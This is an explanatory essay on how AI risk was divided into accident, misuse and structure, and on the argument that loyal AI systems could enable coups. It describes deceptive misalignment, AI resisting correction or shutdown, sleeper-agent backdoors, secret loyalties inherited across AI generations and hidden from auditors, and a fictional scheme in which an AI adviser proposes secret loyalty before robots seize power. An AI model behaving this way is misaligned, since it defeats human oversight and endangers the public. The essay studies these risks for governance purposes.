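# AI-enabled coups and the division of AI risk into accident, misuse and structure

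## Accident, misuse and structure: the scheme of 2019 to 2021

Researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often sort them by how the harm comes about. Accident risk is the risk of harm from an AI system that behaves in ways its makers or users did not intend. Misuse risk is the risk of harm from a person who uses AI unethically, most clearly with malice. Structural risk is the risk of harm that arises when AI changes people's incentives, or when existing incentives push people to build and use AI badly. It does not require anyone to make a mistake or intend harm. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, an article for the law and security site Lawfare, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that the usual division into accident and misuse left out structural risk. Remco Zwetsloot was then a doctoral student in political science at Yale, and Allan Dafoe directed the Center for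 the Governance of AI at the University of Oxford.

Their article came out while people who worried about AI were reexamining their reasons. Many of those reasons had developed from a single argument about a superintelligent machine that nobody could control.

### The classic argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied two of the argument's premises. The orthogonality thesis, which *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) stated with some caveats, is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so a very intelligent machine need not be kind. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with quite different final goals will want many of the same means, such as resources and protection from being switched off. In the argument's scenario, an AI system improves its own intelligence until it far exceeds any human's. Its designers gave it a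 goal, but nobody can write down everything people value, so the goal captures only a part. The system pursues that part with superhuman skill, takes whatever resources help, and stops anyone who tries to correct it. In the standard example, a factory owner tells such a machine to maximise paperclip production, and it turns the world's resources into paperclips. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the case in early essays, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) became its main statement.

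The failure in this story is misalignment. BlueDot's *What is AI alignment?*, an introduction from an organisation that runs AI safety courses, defines alignment as making AI systems try to do what we intend them to do, and splits the problem in two. Misalignment is "outer" when the goal developers specify in training differs from the one they have in mind, and "inner" when the trained system ends up pursuing a different goal from the one they specified. Evolution is the usual analogy for inner misalignment, because it selected humans for reproductive fitness, yet humans came to want many other things. A system might also hide the mismatch by appearing to share its overseers' goals until it can act on its own, which is called deceptive misalignment.

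### Doubts from inside the field

Several people who took AI risk seriously still thought the classic argument was weaker than its influence suggested. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presented his doubts to effective altruists, people who try to work out where money and careers do the most good. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel (2018) questioned whether a single system would leap far ahead of all the others. He also thought the paperclip story got the order of machine learning backwards. In the story, people build a capable mind and then give it a goal, whereas engineers supply the goal or feedback first and the system becomes capable through training on it. He saw no reason why machine learning could not also learn human preferences, since it had already learned to recognise faces and fly helicopters, skills that nobody can specify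 precisely either.

Garfinkel discussed the same subjects at length in an interview that Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) published as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. The interview covered political instability and lock-in as well as alignment, and the "brain in a box" picture, in which one very capable system appears in a world with nothing else like it. Garfinkel wrote in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* that the interview was recorded about a year before its release, so it reflects the debates of 2019 more than those of 2020.

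*A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski, 2019) argues that much of Bostrom's case depended on a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Without that jump, there is less reason to think that one system could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, that people could not solve alignment by trial and error, or that a system would feign cooperation until it was strong enough to stop pretending. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace had by then dropped the assumption of a jump but still saw misalignment as the source of danger. Other writers set alignment aside and pointed to misuse, war between great powers, or competition that slowly erodes human values. These newer arguments were generally less detailed than the old one, and Adamczewski judges that the risks they describe are rarely existential in scale.

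The researcher Richard Ngo left a conference in early 2019 struck by how little the attendees' reasons for thinking AI safety important had in common. His *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) lists at least six arguments, including one about misuse, and a person could accept any one of them while rejecting the rest. Ngo took this variety as weak evidence against the arguments' quality, but he acknowledged that people worried about nuclear weapons in the 1930s might have disagreed just as widely and still been right to worry. *AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo 2020) rebuilt the case for worrying about artificial general intelligence (AGI) without the premise of a sudden jump. Its four premises are that people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, that those AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, that the goals will conflict with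 ours, and that the AIs will gain control of humanity's future.

The reappraisals did not dismiss AI risk. Garfinkel thought AI safety and AI governance were more promising than most fields a person could choose. He criticised the published arguments before the large language models of the 2020s appeared, so his criticism should not count against later evidence. Some of the philosophical questions are still open. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, for instance, are sympathetic to the reply that a state can seek power without destroying every competitor, and that an AI might do the same. For this history, the reappraisals mattered because people could now take AI risk seriously without relying on the paperclip-machine scenario, but had to say which other danger they had in mind.

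### The last step in a causal chain

In early 2019, people usually classified AI risks as either misuse or accident. Zwetsloot and Dafoe defined misuse risk as the possibility that people use AI unethically. The clearest cases involve malicious motives, as when a forger makes a fake video to disrupt an election or an attacker sends out a drone that finds its own target. They defined accident risk as involving harm from AI systems that behave in unintended ways, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes.

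Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both definitions direct the analyst to the last step in a causal chain, the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. They did not object to the definitions themselves. An analyst who looks only at that last step will propose remedies that address only that step, such as ethical guidelines, bans on obviously dangerous tools and punishment for culprits. The chain often starts much earlier, so there are often much earlier chances to prevent the harm.

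Their illustration was the outbreak of the First World War. European armies depended on railways with interlocking schedules, so a government that wanted to mobilise had to do it fast and all at once. On one prominent interpretation, this helped to turn a crisis into a general war, which many of those involved entered for defensive reasons and with great uncertainty about the other side. Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered. If the interpretation is even partly right, the railways made the catastrophe more likely even though they ran as their engineers intended and nobody misused them, so the harm was neither an accident nor misuse.

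This influence runs in two directions. AI can change the structure, meaning the environment and incentives in which people make decisions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought the best-developed example was nuclear deterrence, which rests on each side's ability to strike back after an attack. Better sensors and data processing might let one state track another's submarines and mobile missiles. The other state would then fear losing its deterrent and feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis, even if it did not want war. AI could raise the risk in this way without being used in the fighting. They saw similar mechanisms in cyber conflict, where an advantage for attackers would push states to break into each other's networks first, and in the economy, where AI might favour very large firms, displace workers, or make personal data cheaper to collect and sell.

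The structure also shapes AI. In early 2018 a self-driving car Uber was testing struck and killed a person, and commentators at first blamed a brittle vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but Uber's engineers had switched the brake off. A better vision system would not have changed their reasons for doing so. They feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

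The same pressure is harder to relieve between states. A legislature can impose safety rules on every carmaker at once, but no authority has that power over governments deciding whether to give their weapons more autonomy. Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, thought the United States would do so only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". Each side can fully understand the danger of accidents and still feel that it has to go ahead.

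### The one-agent test

The test behind these examples is whether the risk would have been much lower if one agent involved in the harm had behaved better.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask whether changing something about one person would change the risk. For misuse, that person is the malicious one, who might have had different motives, incentives or access to the technology. For accidents, it is an engineer, who might have been more patient, competent or cautious. If the risk would stay about the same, they suggest looking at structure. They compare such cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than which event set it off.

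The drone attack fits the misuse side easily, since it would not happen if either the attacker's motive or the drone were missing. The nuclear case is structural. With a calmer leader in charge of one state, its submarines would be as exposed as before and its rival would still have to guess what it will do. The Uber crash is a mixed case. A more cautious engineer might have left the brake on, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe granted that more and better engineers might have helped, but a replacement would have faced the same career and market pressures. The test therefore gives an answer of degree, which also depends on whom one counts as an agent. Changing Uber's behaviour looks like most of the solution if the company is treated as a single actor, but less so if it is treated as one firm in a race, because the other firms' incentives would remain.

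Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted structure to complement the other two perspectives, and they expected the three to overlap. They used the Uber crash precisely because it looked at first like a plain accident, and they noted that someone could also bring about a military escalation or a loss of privacy on purpose. Dafoe's slides *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, which credit the idea to both men, list eight structural sources of risk: diffuse harms and benefits, high uncertainty, fast change, irreversible achievements, unclear responsibility, dual-use tools that are broadly available, technical difficulty and competitive incentives. The same eight items appear earlier in the slides as reasons why AI will be hard to govern. These conditions can contribute to a misuse or an accident as easily as to a war nobody wanted.

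### Three pictures of advanced AI

The next year, *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2020) tied the scheme to the broader question of what sort of thing advanced AI will be, and distinguished three perspectives on it. From the superintelligence perspective, the central problem is an AI agent with cognitive abilities vastly superior to those of humans. Bostrom and Yudkowsky take this perspective, which Dafoe thought most illuminating if AI takes off fast. From the ecology perspective, there are many AI systems, some like agents and others more like services or corporations, and humans may lose their place without any single moment of takeover. Robin Hanson's *Age of Em* describes one such world, in which machine minds displace people economically. The third perspective treats AI as a general purpose technology like steam power or electricity, which could transform societies even if no individual system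 were especially impressive. Dafoe's concerns from this perspective included inequality, oligopoly, shifts in military power and easier repression.

Dafoe said that these views do not exclude one another. Someone whose main fear is superintelligence still has reason to study the political and economic conditions in which it would emerge. A race between developers tempts each of them to cut corners on safety. If one of them succeeds in building a superintelligence it controls, someone must still decide how to organise that control and share the gains, which Dafoe called the problem of constitution design.

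The perspectives lead to different priorities. If one gives more weight to a superintelligence that improves itself rapidly and soon, it makes more sense to concentrate on the few groups likely to build it and on their safety expertise. On the ecology and general purpose technology perspectives, the risk is spread over many scenarios and institutions, so giving them more weight increases the need for economists, lawyers and scholars of international relations. Dafoe associated structural risk with these two perspectives, especially general purpose technology. His example was the combustion engine, which brought urban sprawl, blitzkrieg, strategic bombers and climate change. These effects are hard to blame on the negligence or malign intent of any one person or group.

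### Where misalignment sits

This scheme classes a misaligned superintelligence as an accident, even if it ends human control, because the system behaves in a way its makers did not intend. In 2018 Garfinkel had already divided the case for working on AI into instability, lock-in and accidents, and put runaway superintelligence under accidents. Dafoe observed in 2020 that many analyses from the superintelligence perspective describe risk in terms of misuse or accident.

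His wording had moved a little by then. In 2019 an accident meant unintended behaviour by the system. In 2020 it meant unintended harm which the developers could in principle have foreseen or prevented, and that brings responsibility into the definition itself. Dafoe wrote that misuse and accident both place responsibility on a person or group who could have averted the harm through better motivation, caution or technical competence. The line between them then marks what that person lacked. A bad actor lacked good motives; a careless or unskilled developer lacked something else, and needs different treatment. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had matched remedies and expertise to each perspective in roughly this way:

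| Perspective | Whose behaviour to change | Typical remedies | Whom to consult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A malicious or unethical user | Limits on access, review of research before publication, punishment | Experts on other dual-use fields, such as biotechnology |
| Accident | An engineer or developer | More interpretable and robust systems, more care and competence | Machine-learning scientists and engineers |
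| Structure | Many actors together | Regulation, legal liability, shared norms, international agreements | Social scientists and historians |

All the agents in the table are human. In the classic argument, the misaligned machine has its own goals and plans, and may deceive the people around it. The scheme treats this plotting as an engineering failure, and the analyst asks what the developers should have done. That is reasonable for a guide to policy, since laws and institutions act on people, but it means that harm planned by a machine can be classed as an accident.

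The scheme also depends on the term "alignment", which writers define differently. BlueDot's definition refers to what "we" intend. Ngo called an AI's goals misaligned if they aim at outcomes undesirable "by our standards", and in his argument "we" are humanity. An AI system that faithfully carries out a tyrant's orders is aligned with its user's intentions, so the harm is misuse, but its goals also look misaligned by humanity's standards. From here on, "misalignment" is used in the narrower sense of a system pursuing goals other than those its developers or users meant it to have. This definition works well enough as long as the developers and users want the same thing.

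From 2024, a new concern spread that a few people could use AI systems loyal to them to seize state power illegitimately or to monopolise power in other ways. Writers on the subject call such a seizure an AI-enabled coup. Did this concern grow out of the thinking of 2019 to 2021, and does it undermine that thinking's distinction between misuse and misalignment?

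## How loyal AI systems could let a few people seize power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, take over a state, including an established democracy. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the companies or government projects that build the most capable AI. They do not estimate how many such people would want to seize power. They doubt that a plotter would start out intending to take over a state, and think it more plausible that someone would seek a moderate amount of power at first and then seek more.

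Their argument begins with ordinary coups, and with how many people have to go along with one.

### Why coups have needed people

In a military coup, which is usually quick, officers send troops to seize important buildings and declare that they are in charge. An executive coup happens more slowly, as a head of state packs the courts and the legislature with loyalists and changes the law until nobody can stop him. There may be no single day on which the old system ended. Davidson's main example of an executive coup is Venezuela, which was a democracy for decades before it became authoritarian. Both kinds of coup need many people to cooperate, or at least not to resist.

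A coup can have very few active participants. Davidson and colleagues cite cases in which 150 soldiers overthrew the president of Gabon, 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin), and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. The political scientist Naunihal Singh offers an explanation in *Seizing Power*, which Davidson summarised in the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*.

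According to Singh, nobody in the armed forces wants a bloodbath, so in a crisis most soldiers want to be on the winning side. Each guesses which side that will be from what the others appear to be doing. Soldiers who hate the government may therefore keep enforcing its orders, because they expect everyone else to do so and expect trouble if they stop. The same soldiers may obey the plotters for the same reason. Either situation can sustain itself, and the plotters' main task is to change whom soldiers expect the others to obey. This is why plotters capture radio stations and announce, without exaggerating too wildly, that they have already won. They may also gather the senior commanders, tell them that everyone in the room has agreed to the coup, and wait for an objection. If none comes, each commander has seen the others accept it. A tenth of an army can win this way even if the rest would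 prefer the old government, as long as the rest don't discover that they share this preference.

The same logic protects stable democracies. American soldiers expect one another to obey the Constitution, so a general who announced a coup would have trouble convincing anyone that it would succeed. Even after a successful coup, the plotters need soldiers, civil servants and a working economy, and the people who supply these can refuse. Davidson mentioned a military government in Ghana that faced such widespread dissatisfaction that it handed power back to a more democratic regime.

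Refusing orders doesn't always stop a power grab. Davidson and colleagues give the example of the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, when the US attorney general and his deputy left office rather than fire the prosecutor investigating President Nixon, and the next official in line fired the prosecutor. But refusals make a power grab slower and more public, and they give other people time to react.

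### What changes when AI replaces people

Davidson and colleagues assume AI that outperforms top human experts in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and cyberattack, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers and manual workers. They acknowledged in April 2025 that existing systems fell far short of this. The most important step in their argument is AI replacing people entirely, which Davidson called a "phase shift" in an interview rebroadcast in The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. A leader still depends on soldiers and civil servants if AI only helps them do their jobs, but not if it does the whole job.

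Replacing soldiers with robots also changes the situation Singh describes, in which soldiers make up their minds during the crisis by watching one another. How a military robot behaves in a crisis depends largely on what people decided months or years earlier, when they trained it and settled whose orders it should follow. Somebody who controlled those decisions might not need to persuade anyone during the crisis. Not every machine would have to be loyal, either. Davidson told Filan that 10% could be enough if the other 90% defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis. His example depends heavily on that default. The plotters would again need superior force if the other machines would defend the legislature, or if most of the army were still human and willing to fight.

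AI could also help a new ruler keep power after a coup. Strikes and civil disobedience lose their force if machines can do the strikers' jobs. The ruler could eventually replace even the coup's supporters with AI, and would then not have to share power with them or fear them.

Davidson and colleagues name three risk factors: singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access. "Loyalty" here refers to behaviour. A system is loyal to a person if it follows that person's orders, or serves their interests, when these conflict with the law or everyone else's wishes.

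### Singular loyalty

An AI system has singular loyalty if its builders openly make it obey one person or a small group. Davidson and colleagues do not expect this by default, because government and military systems will face scrutiny and many people will want these systems to follow the law. But they worry that leaders could get obedient systems anyway, for reasons mostly unrelated to planning a coup.

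In one hypothetical example, a company trains an AI to replace its senior engineers. Some staff want it to refuse unethical instructions, but managers argue that this would hurt productivity, so the AI carries out any legal instruction. In a military example, officials rush to buy robot soldiers because of a tense rivalry with another power. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without clearly settling which comes first. In a third example, a popular president demands that AI across the executive branch put presidential directives first. Officials resign and the press objects, but the courts allow it.

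Leaders have legitimate authority, so an AI that ignored them would be useless, but it is hard to specify when the AI should stop obeying. In a constitutional crisis, different authorities may disagree about what is legal, and an AI system that knows only what its operators tell it is easier to fool than a person who reads the news. Current autonomous weapons avoid the problem because human operators are responsible for checking that orders are lawful. If militaries removed the operators without making the AI responsible for this check, a commander-in-chief would have an army that never refuses orders. Davidson thinks this would violate the clear intention of the US Constitution, but is not confident that a line-by-line reading would forbid it, since the drafters did not have robot armies in mind.

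### Secret loyalty

An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve its institution but actually serves someone else. Davidson and colleagues compare it to a spy. Such a system would behave much like a deceptively misaligned one, but a person would have deliberately given it its hidden aim.

Researchers have already built simple versions, known as sleeper agents. One of these might write secure code until its input gives the year as 2026, and then write code with security holes. Davidson regards them as little more than a proof of concept. They depend on a fixed trigger, which a cautious user can often remove by rewording everything the system receives. He worries about a system that, like a human spy, would understand its situation and decide when to act without needing a trigger.

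In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues thought it would be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent AI system without anyone noticing, because the work would be extensive and the result easy to discover. They expect this to change once AI systems do most of the research that improves AI. A chief executive could then have AI systems insert the loyalty, with few human researchers left to notice. Each generation of AI would help build the next and could pass the loyalty on, until descendants of the original system were designing military equipment. The loyalty might have been inserted several generations before a defence ministry tested the equipment it was buying.

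Methods for detecting hidden loyalties will improve too. Auditors can test a system's behaviour on a huge range of inputs, examine its internal workings and search its training data. Davidson and colleagues worry that auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are auditing, or too little access to its models and data. They do not claim that hiding a loyalty is inherently easier than finding one.

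### Exclusive access

Singular and secret loyalties are most dangerous after a government has put AI systems in important positions. Exclusive access, in which a few people have far stronger AI capabilities than everyone else, could matter before then. In Davidson's standard case, a small group inside a leading project diverts a little of the project's computing power to run many superhuman AI systems that work on how the group can gain power.

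Seizing power this way requires a wide gap between the leading project and the rest, and then between a few people in that project and their colleagues. Davidson and colleagues give three reasons to expect the first gap. Costs at the frontier are rising so fast that few organisations will be able to pay them. A government might merge the leading projects for security. And an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and progress accelerates, could turn a small lead into a large one. Davidson estimated a 40% chance that, within four months of AI research being fully automated, software improvements alone would produce as much progress as three years at recent rates. GPT-2 and ChatGPT were released roughly three years apart.

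The project's executives could restrict dangerous capabilities to a handful of people and exempt themselves from the restriction. Automation would also remove the main reason hundreds of researchers currently need access to the best models.

Davidson and colleagues also list evidence that AI development is becoming less concentrated. By their count, four groups trained the most expensive models between 2000 and 2020, and more than twenty have done so since. The computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold each year, so less wealthy developers can often match the frontier a year or two later. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 suggested that catching up could be cheap. Davidson and colleagues judge these trends weaker than the ones that favour concentration, but that judgement depends heavily on an intelligence explosion, in which a few months could bring several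 years' worth of progress. A developer a year behind would then be too far back to compete, though it would still be a serious rival if progress stayed at its present pace.

### How much labour one company could command

To show what exclusive access might be worth, Davidson and colleagues estimate how many human-level AI workers the largest AI company could run in 2030. They start from a forecast by the research group Epoch AI that this company will have the equivalent of 100 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit. Each performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and they assume 40% utilisation:

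10⁸ chips × 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second × 0.4 ≈ 10²³ operations a second

They then divide by the human brain's computation, which an earlier estimate puts between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. If AI uses each operation as efficiently as a brain does, the result is between a million and ten billion copies. Each copy counts as almost five workers, because an AI system can work 8,760 hours a year and the average American works about 1,800.

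| Operations a second in a human brain | AI copies | Equivalent human workers |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 1 million | 5 million |
| 10¹⁵ | 100 million | 500 million |
| 10¹³ | 10 billion | 50 billion |

This range comes entirely from the brain estimate, which spans a factor of 10,000, so an error of a factor of two or even ten in the chip forecast would matter much less. Davidson and colleagues favour the high end, partly because recent AI has achieved a lot with relatively little computation, and partly because AIs doing AI research would probably find further efficiencies.

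Davidson and colleagues claim that AI could put orders of magnitude more labour into military research, cyberattack and strategic planning than the entire world does today. This is much easier to defend with the higher estimate of 50 billion extra workers than with the lower one of five million. Around 20 million people, counted as full-time workers, do research and development worldwide. Five million more would be a quarter of that, which is impressive but not obviously enough to overwhelm a state. Fifty billion would be 2,500 times as many. A conspirator would also have only part of the company's computing power. One per cent, the share Davidson mentions in the exclusive access case, would run between 10,000 and 100 million copies.

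The figures are for copies of a human-level worker, but a company might do better with fewer, more capable systems. It could also run fewer copies at a higher speed. A system that thinks ten times as fast as a person and never stops would do about a month of human thinking in a day.

More recent data suggest the chip forecast is ambitious but possible. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, an essay from Epoch AI, estimates the capacity of OpenAI's data centres at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. If that was the total at the end of 2025, it would have to grow about 2.3-fold a year to reach 100 million by the end of 2030. OpenAI expects its data centres' power capacity to rise from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI calculates that reaching 12 gigawatts would require capacity to grow 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold a year between 2023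 and 2025. Power is only a rough guide to computation, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

The harder question is whether the rest of the industry can keep up. *Largest AI Data Center*, another Epoch AI analysis, counts 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide through 2025, so the forecast gives one company about five times everything sold by then. Supply is growing quickly. Broadcom's shipments of one family of AI chips, called TPUs, doubled in a single quarter to reach 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. But OpenAI and Anthropic have been expanding faster than the industry as a whole, and they cannot take a larger share forever. At some point the total would have to grow faster, when spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* still judged it feasible for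 the trends to continue to the end of the decade, and named investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the likeliest things to break them. (Davidson sits on Epoch's board.)

### The Nathan Reeves scenario

Davidson and colleagues illustrate how the risk factors combine with a fictional story set in 2030. The US government merges the country's leading AI work into Project Prometheus and gives Dr Nathan Reeves very broad authority to run it. Once the project has an AI that can improve itself, Reeves gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. As superintelligence nears, he begins to fear that the Pentagon will turn his technology into a weapon. An AI adviser that only he can use proposes making all future systems secretly loyal to him.

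Reeves gives the order, and each generation of AI passes the loyalty to its successor. Outside organisations test the systems but don't detect the loyalty, because Project Prometheus is far more advanced than they are. The military deploys drones, tanks and communication networks that these systems helped to create. When the president moves to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves has combat robots that the generals cannot override surround the White House, and he declares himself head of state.

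Each risk factor makes another easier to bring about. AI systems that do research and openly obey their leaders can build secretly loyal systems without any human colleague's agreement. Leaders with exclusive access to advanced AI can use it to plan this work and hide the secret loyalty from auditors. Davidson and colleagues add that secret loyalty can widen the gap in access, because a secretly loyal system could help its principal fully while giving everyone else poor work or misleading advice. They therefore think the combined risk is higher than it would be if the factors were independent.

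The story shows that the steps fit together, but not how likely they are. Everything Reeves tries works the first time. He also runs the project that builds the AI and has authority from the state, while most real candidates for seizing power would have only one of these advantages.

### Military and conventional routes

Davidson and colleagues describe four ways in which military AI could enable a coup. The chain of command might give too much weight to one person's orders. The systems might carry secret loyalties to someone outside that chain. An actor with far superior hacking ability might take control of some systems and disable others. Or someone might use AI and automated factories to build a new force in secret, in months rather than years and without workers who could alert the authorities. Only the secret build-up could happen before the armed forces widely deploy autonomous systems,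 but it requires far more capable AI and factories.

Conventional routes to seizing power don't require robot soldiers. AI could worsen the background conditions, for example by causing mass unemployment. It could also make a government less dependent on its citizens. Political scientists describe a "resource curse" in countries where the state gets its revenue from oil or minerals and so depends less on taxpayers, and revenue from AI companies might have a similar effect. A head of state could also use superior AI for propaganda, surveillance, legal strategy and the selective prosecution of opponents, and so speed up the kind of executive coup that happened in Venezuela without AI.

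In one of the conventional scenarios, an AI adviser serves the purpose that a captured radio station served in earlier coups. Most of the military has come to rely on the same adviser, and a few officers compromise it so that it tells everyone the coup already has broad support. Singh's theory applies almost unchanged because human soldiers still make the decisions.

These routes need different levels of AI. Davidson thought in 2025 that existing systems could do a good deal of surveillance and online censorship, which might be enough to worsen democratic decline or help a military coup. Complete control by one person would need AI that could replace nearly everyone whose cooperation a ruler now needs.

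### Heads of state and company leaders as plotters

A head of state can seek obedient military AI openly, by claiming that a commander-in-chief is entitled to it. Davidson pointed out that someone who has already announced a plan runs no risk of getting caught carrying it out. The plan also requires no brilliant strategy, since the value of an obedient army is obvious. But acting openly would give legislators, judges, officers and procurement officials time to object, and a president would have to beat them politically. A president also does not control the best AI by default, and would have to intervene heavily in its development to get exclusive access.

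Davidson considers the danger greatest where the executive already dominates, as in China and Russia, because the leader there has completed the first half of the process. Many competing AI companies would offer only limited protection, because even with a hundred of them, a government would still choose which systems to install and whom they obey.

A company leader is in almost the opposite position, with exclusive access that comes with the job and few outside checks on it. But no army would knowingly accept weapons loyal to a supplier's chief executive, so the loyalty has to be secret. There are also fewer historical precedents. Companies have helped to arrange coups, most famously the American fruit companies in the so-called banana republics, but Davidson knew of no arms manufacturer that had used its own weapons to take over its own country. He suggested that this is because soldiers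 operate the weapons and several rival firms supply them. Autonomous weapons would remove the first obstacle, and one company's monopoly on the best AI might remove the second.

Davidson conceded several practical difficulties for a company plotter:

- **Later detection.** A loyalty that passes every test today might fail a new one in five years, if someone has kept a copy of the model. Records of the training data might survive, and employees or outside users might run tests that the plotter never anticipated.
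- **Many separate systems.** A general-purpose model would probably not control every drone and robot itself. Armed forces will have hundreds of specialised systems that interact in complicated ways. The company's AI would have to help design all this equipment so that one person could ultimately control it, and Davidson thinks this might turn out to be impossible.
- **Military security.** Armed forces already worry about foreign spies in AI companies. Contractors, with their own staff or with other AI, might review the designs and spot the flaw.
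- **Rival suppliers.** If another company's AI runs half of the military, controlling one company's systems may not be enough.

Filan added that an executive who had just taught an AI to hide its loyalties might reasonably wonder whether it was also hiding some from the executive. Davidson doubted that this would deter many. He thought a company that had already judged its AI safe enough to sell widely would have little new reason to distrust it. But he accepted that a plotter would want to spread the system faster than rivals spread theirs, which would give a company that took misalignment seriously some reason to hesitate.

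These obstacles matter more for the company route, because most of them make secrecy harder. The head of state's main obstacle is political opposition, which better auditing would do little to strengthen. The obstacles to secrecy are also hard to assess in advance, which itself deters plotters. A plotter might not know until late whether the loyalty would survive inspection, and the penalty for being wrong would be severe. Davidson expects superintelligent AI to solve this problem eventually, but thinks that for most of an intelligence explosion it might still advise the plotter that they could get caught.

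### How likely Davidson thinks it is

In a podcast interview first published in July 2025 as the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments*, Davidson gave his best-known estimate, guessing that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States in the next thirty years was about 10%. In The Cognitive Revolution's transcript of the interview, he put the risk at around 2% based on existing political trends alone, ignoring AI. Most of the 10% therefore comes from his expectation that AI will advance quickly without effective constraints on AI companies or the president. He added that he would be very surprised if anyone was planning such a coup at the time.

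He gave the same figure on AXRP, without a time limit, and called it "very made up". His rough reasoning starts with conditions he thinks are fairly likely, including a very small number of companies developing superintelligence and executives who want somewhat more power than they have. He thinks two further steps are less likely than not, and suggested 40% for each. Someone would have to do something egregious, such as ordering that an AI be given a secret loyalty, before the world had put checks in place, and the plan would then have to work technically. Together these steps give 16%, so the total would be 10% if the likelier conditions had a combined probability of about 60%. He also wondered whether the number should be higher, since a company and a head of state offer separate routes to the same result.

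The estimate is one researcher's guess, and changing either of the 40% figures by 20 percentage points would change it by half. Davidson declined to estimate the risk for the next five years. He said there was some risk in that period, but only because AI might automate its own research within about three years, and a few people might control superintelligence a year after that.

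## The case that the coup concern grew out of structural thinking

The coup argument depends on the older observation that rulers need soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate with them. By 2018, researchers in AI governance, the field that studies how institutions should handle advanced AI, were asking what would happen if machines removed that need. One of them was Dafoe, who soon afterwards helped develop the division of AI risk into accident, misuse and structure. Much of the coup argument's political background is easy to find in what he and Garfinkel wrote, but the evidence that Davidson and colleagues got it from them is much weaker.

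### Dafoe on political power

In *Governing the AI Revolution*, a talk at Stanford, Dafoe (2018) named reinforced authoritarianism as one of the extreme challenges AI might pose, along with mass job losses and a world market dominated by a few firms. In a much longer research agenda that August, he described four sources of catastrophic risk, only one of which was misaligned superhuman AI. He listed "robust totalitarianism" first, ahead of war between great powers. Lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons and ubiquitous sensors could all support such a regime. Power could move away from publics "towards elites and especially leaders", and democracies could become vulnerable to backsliding and capture.

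In one sentence of the agenda, Dafoe came very close to the coup argument. He wrote that autonomous weapons could let a dictator repress people without the consent of officers and soldiers, which had historically been one check on leaders. Davidson and colleagues worry about losing the same check, but Dafoe was describing a dictator who already has power and uses the weapons to keep it.

The agenda opens with a scenario that resembles the coup report even more closely. A leading AI lab concludes that with a big push it could reach superhuman capabilities in strategic domains within 6 to 24 months. These domains might include strategy, persuasion, cyber operations and AI research itself, which is close to the coup report's list. Dafoe then asks which capabilities will come first, how to build them safely, and how to stop firms and countries from racing. He writes as if advising the lab, whose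 leaders Davidson and colleagues treat as possible coup plotters.

He also considered ways in which AI might strengthen citizens. Personal AI advisers could make it easier to take part in politics and be well informed. Software could help people coordinate, for example by letting a voter promise to support a third-party candidate if 40% of the other voters agreed to do the same. Some cryptographic methods might let the authorities search data for evidence of crime without seeing the data. Still, he expected cheap surveillance to first shift power towards whoever could use the information, plausibly governments.

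Dafoe thought these questions about domestic politics were generally less relevant if AGI was coming soon, for example within ten years. This is a difficulty for the continuity view, because Davidson and colleagues worry most about rapid progress, while Dafoe was thinking about slower changes in the balance between states and citizens.

In 2020 Dafoe included these changes among the possible routes to existential catastrophe. Winner-take-all markets, the displacement of workers and authoritarian surveillance could make the world much more unequal and undemocratic. In the extreme case, he wrote, AI could bring about global totalitarianism and permanently lock in bad values. He thought this danger was easier to see from the ecology and general purpose technology perspectives, which he associated with structural risk, than from the superintelligence perspective. In his account, then, the threat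 to democracy is part of structural thinking. The worst outcome in the coup report is similar. Davidson and colleagues suggest that people who seized the country with the most advanced AI could then take control of the rest of the world, and might use AI to preserve their goals indefinitely.

Dafoe's 2022 chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* mentions coups in discussing what researchers sometimes call the control problem, the problem of making an advanced AI do what people intend. For readers who find out-of-control AI implausible, Dafoe suggested starting with an older version of the problem, which is how societies control corporations, armies and political parties. Societies' solutions are a patchwork that sometimes fails catastrophically, for example in a military coup. He expected this political control problem and the AI control problem to "intertwine and compound" as AI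 becomes more capable and strengthens some of these bodies.

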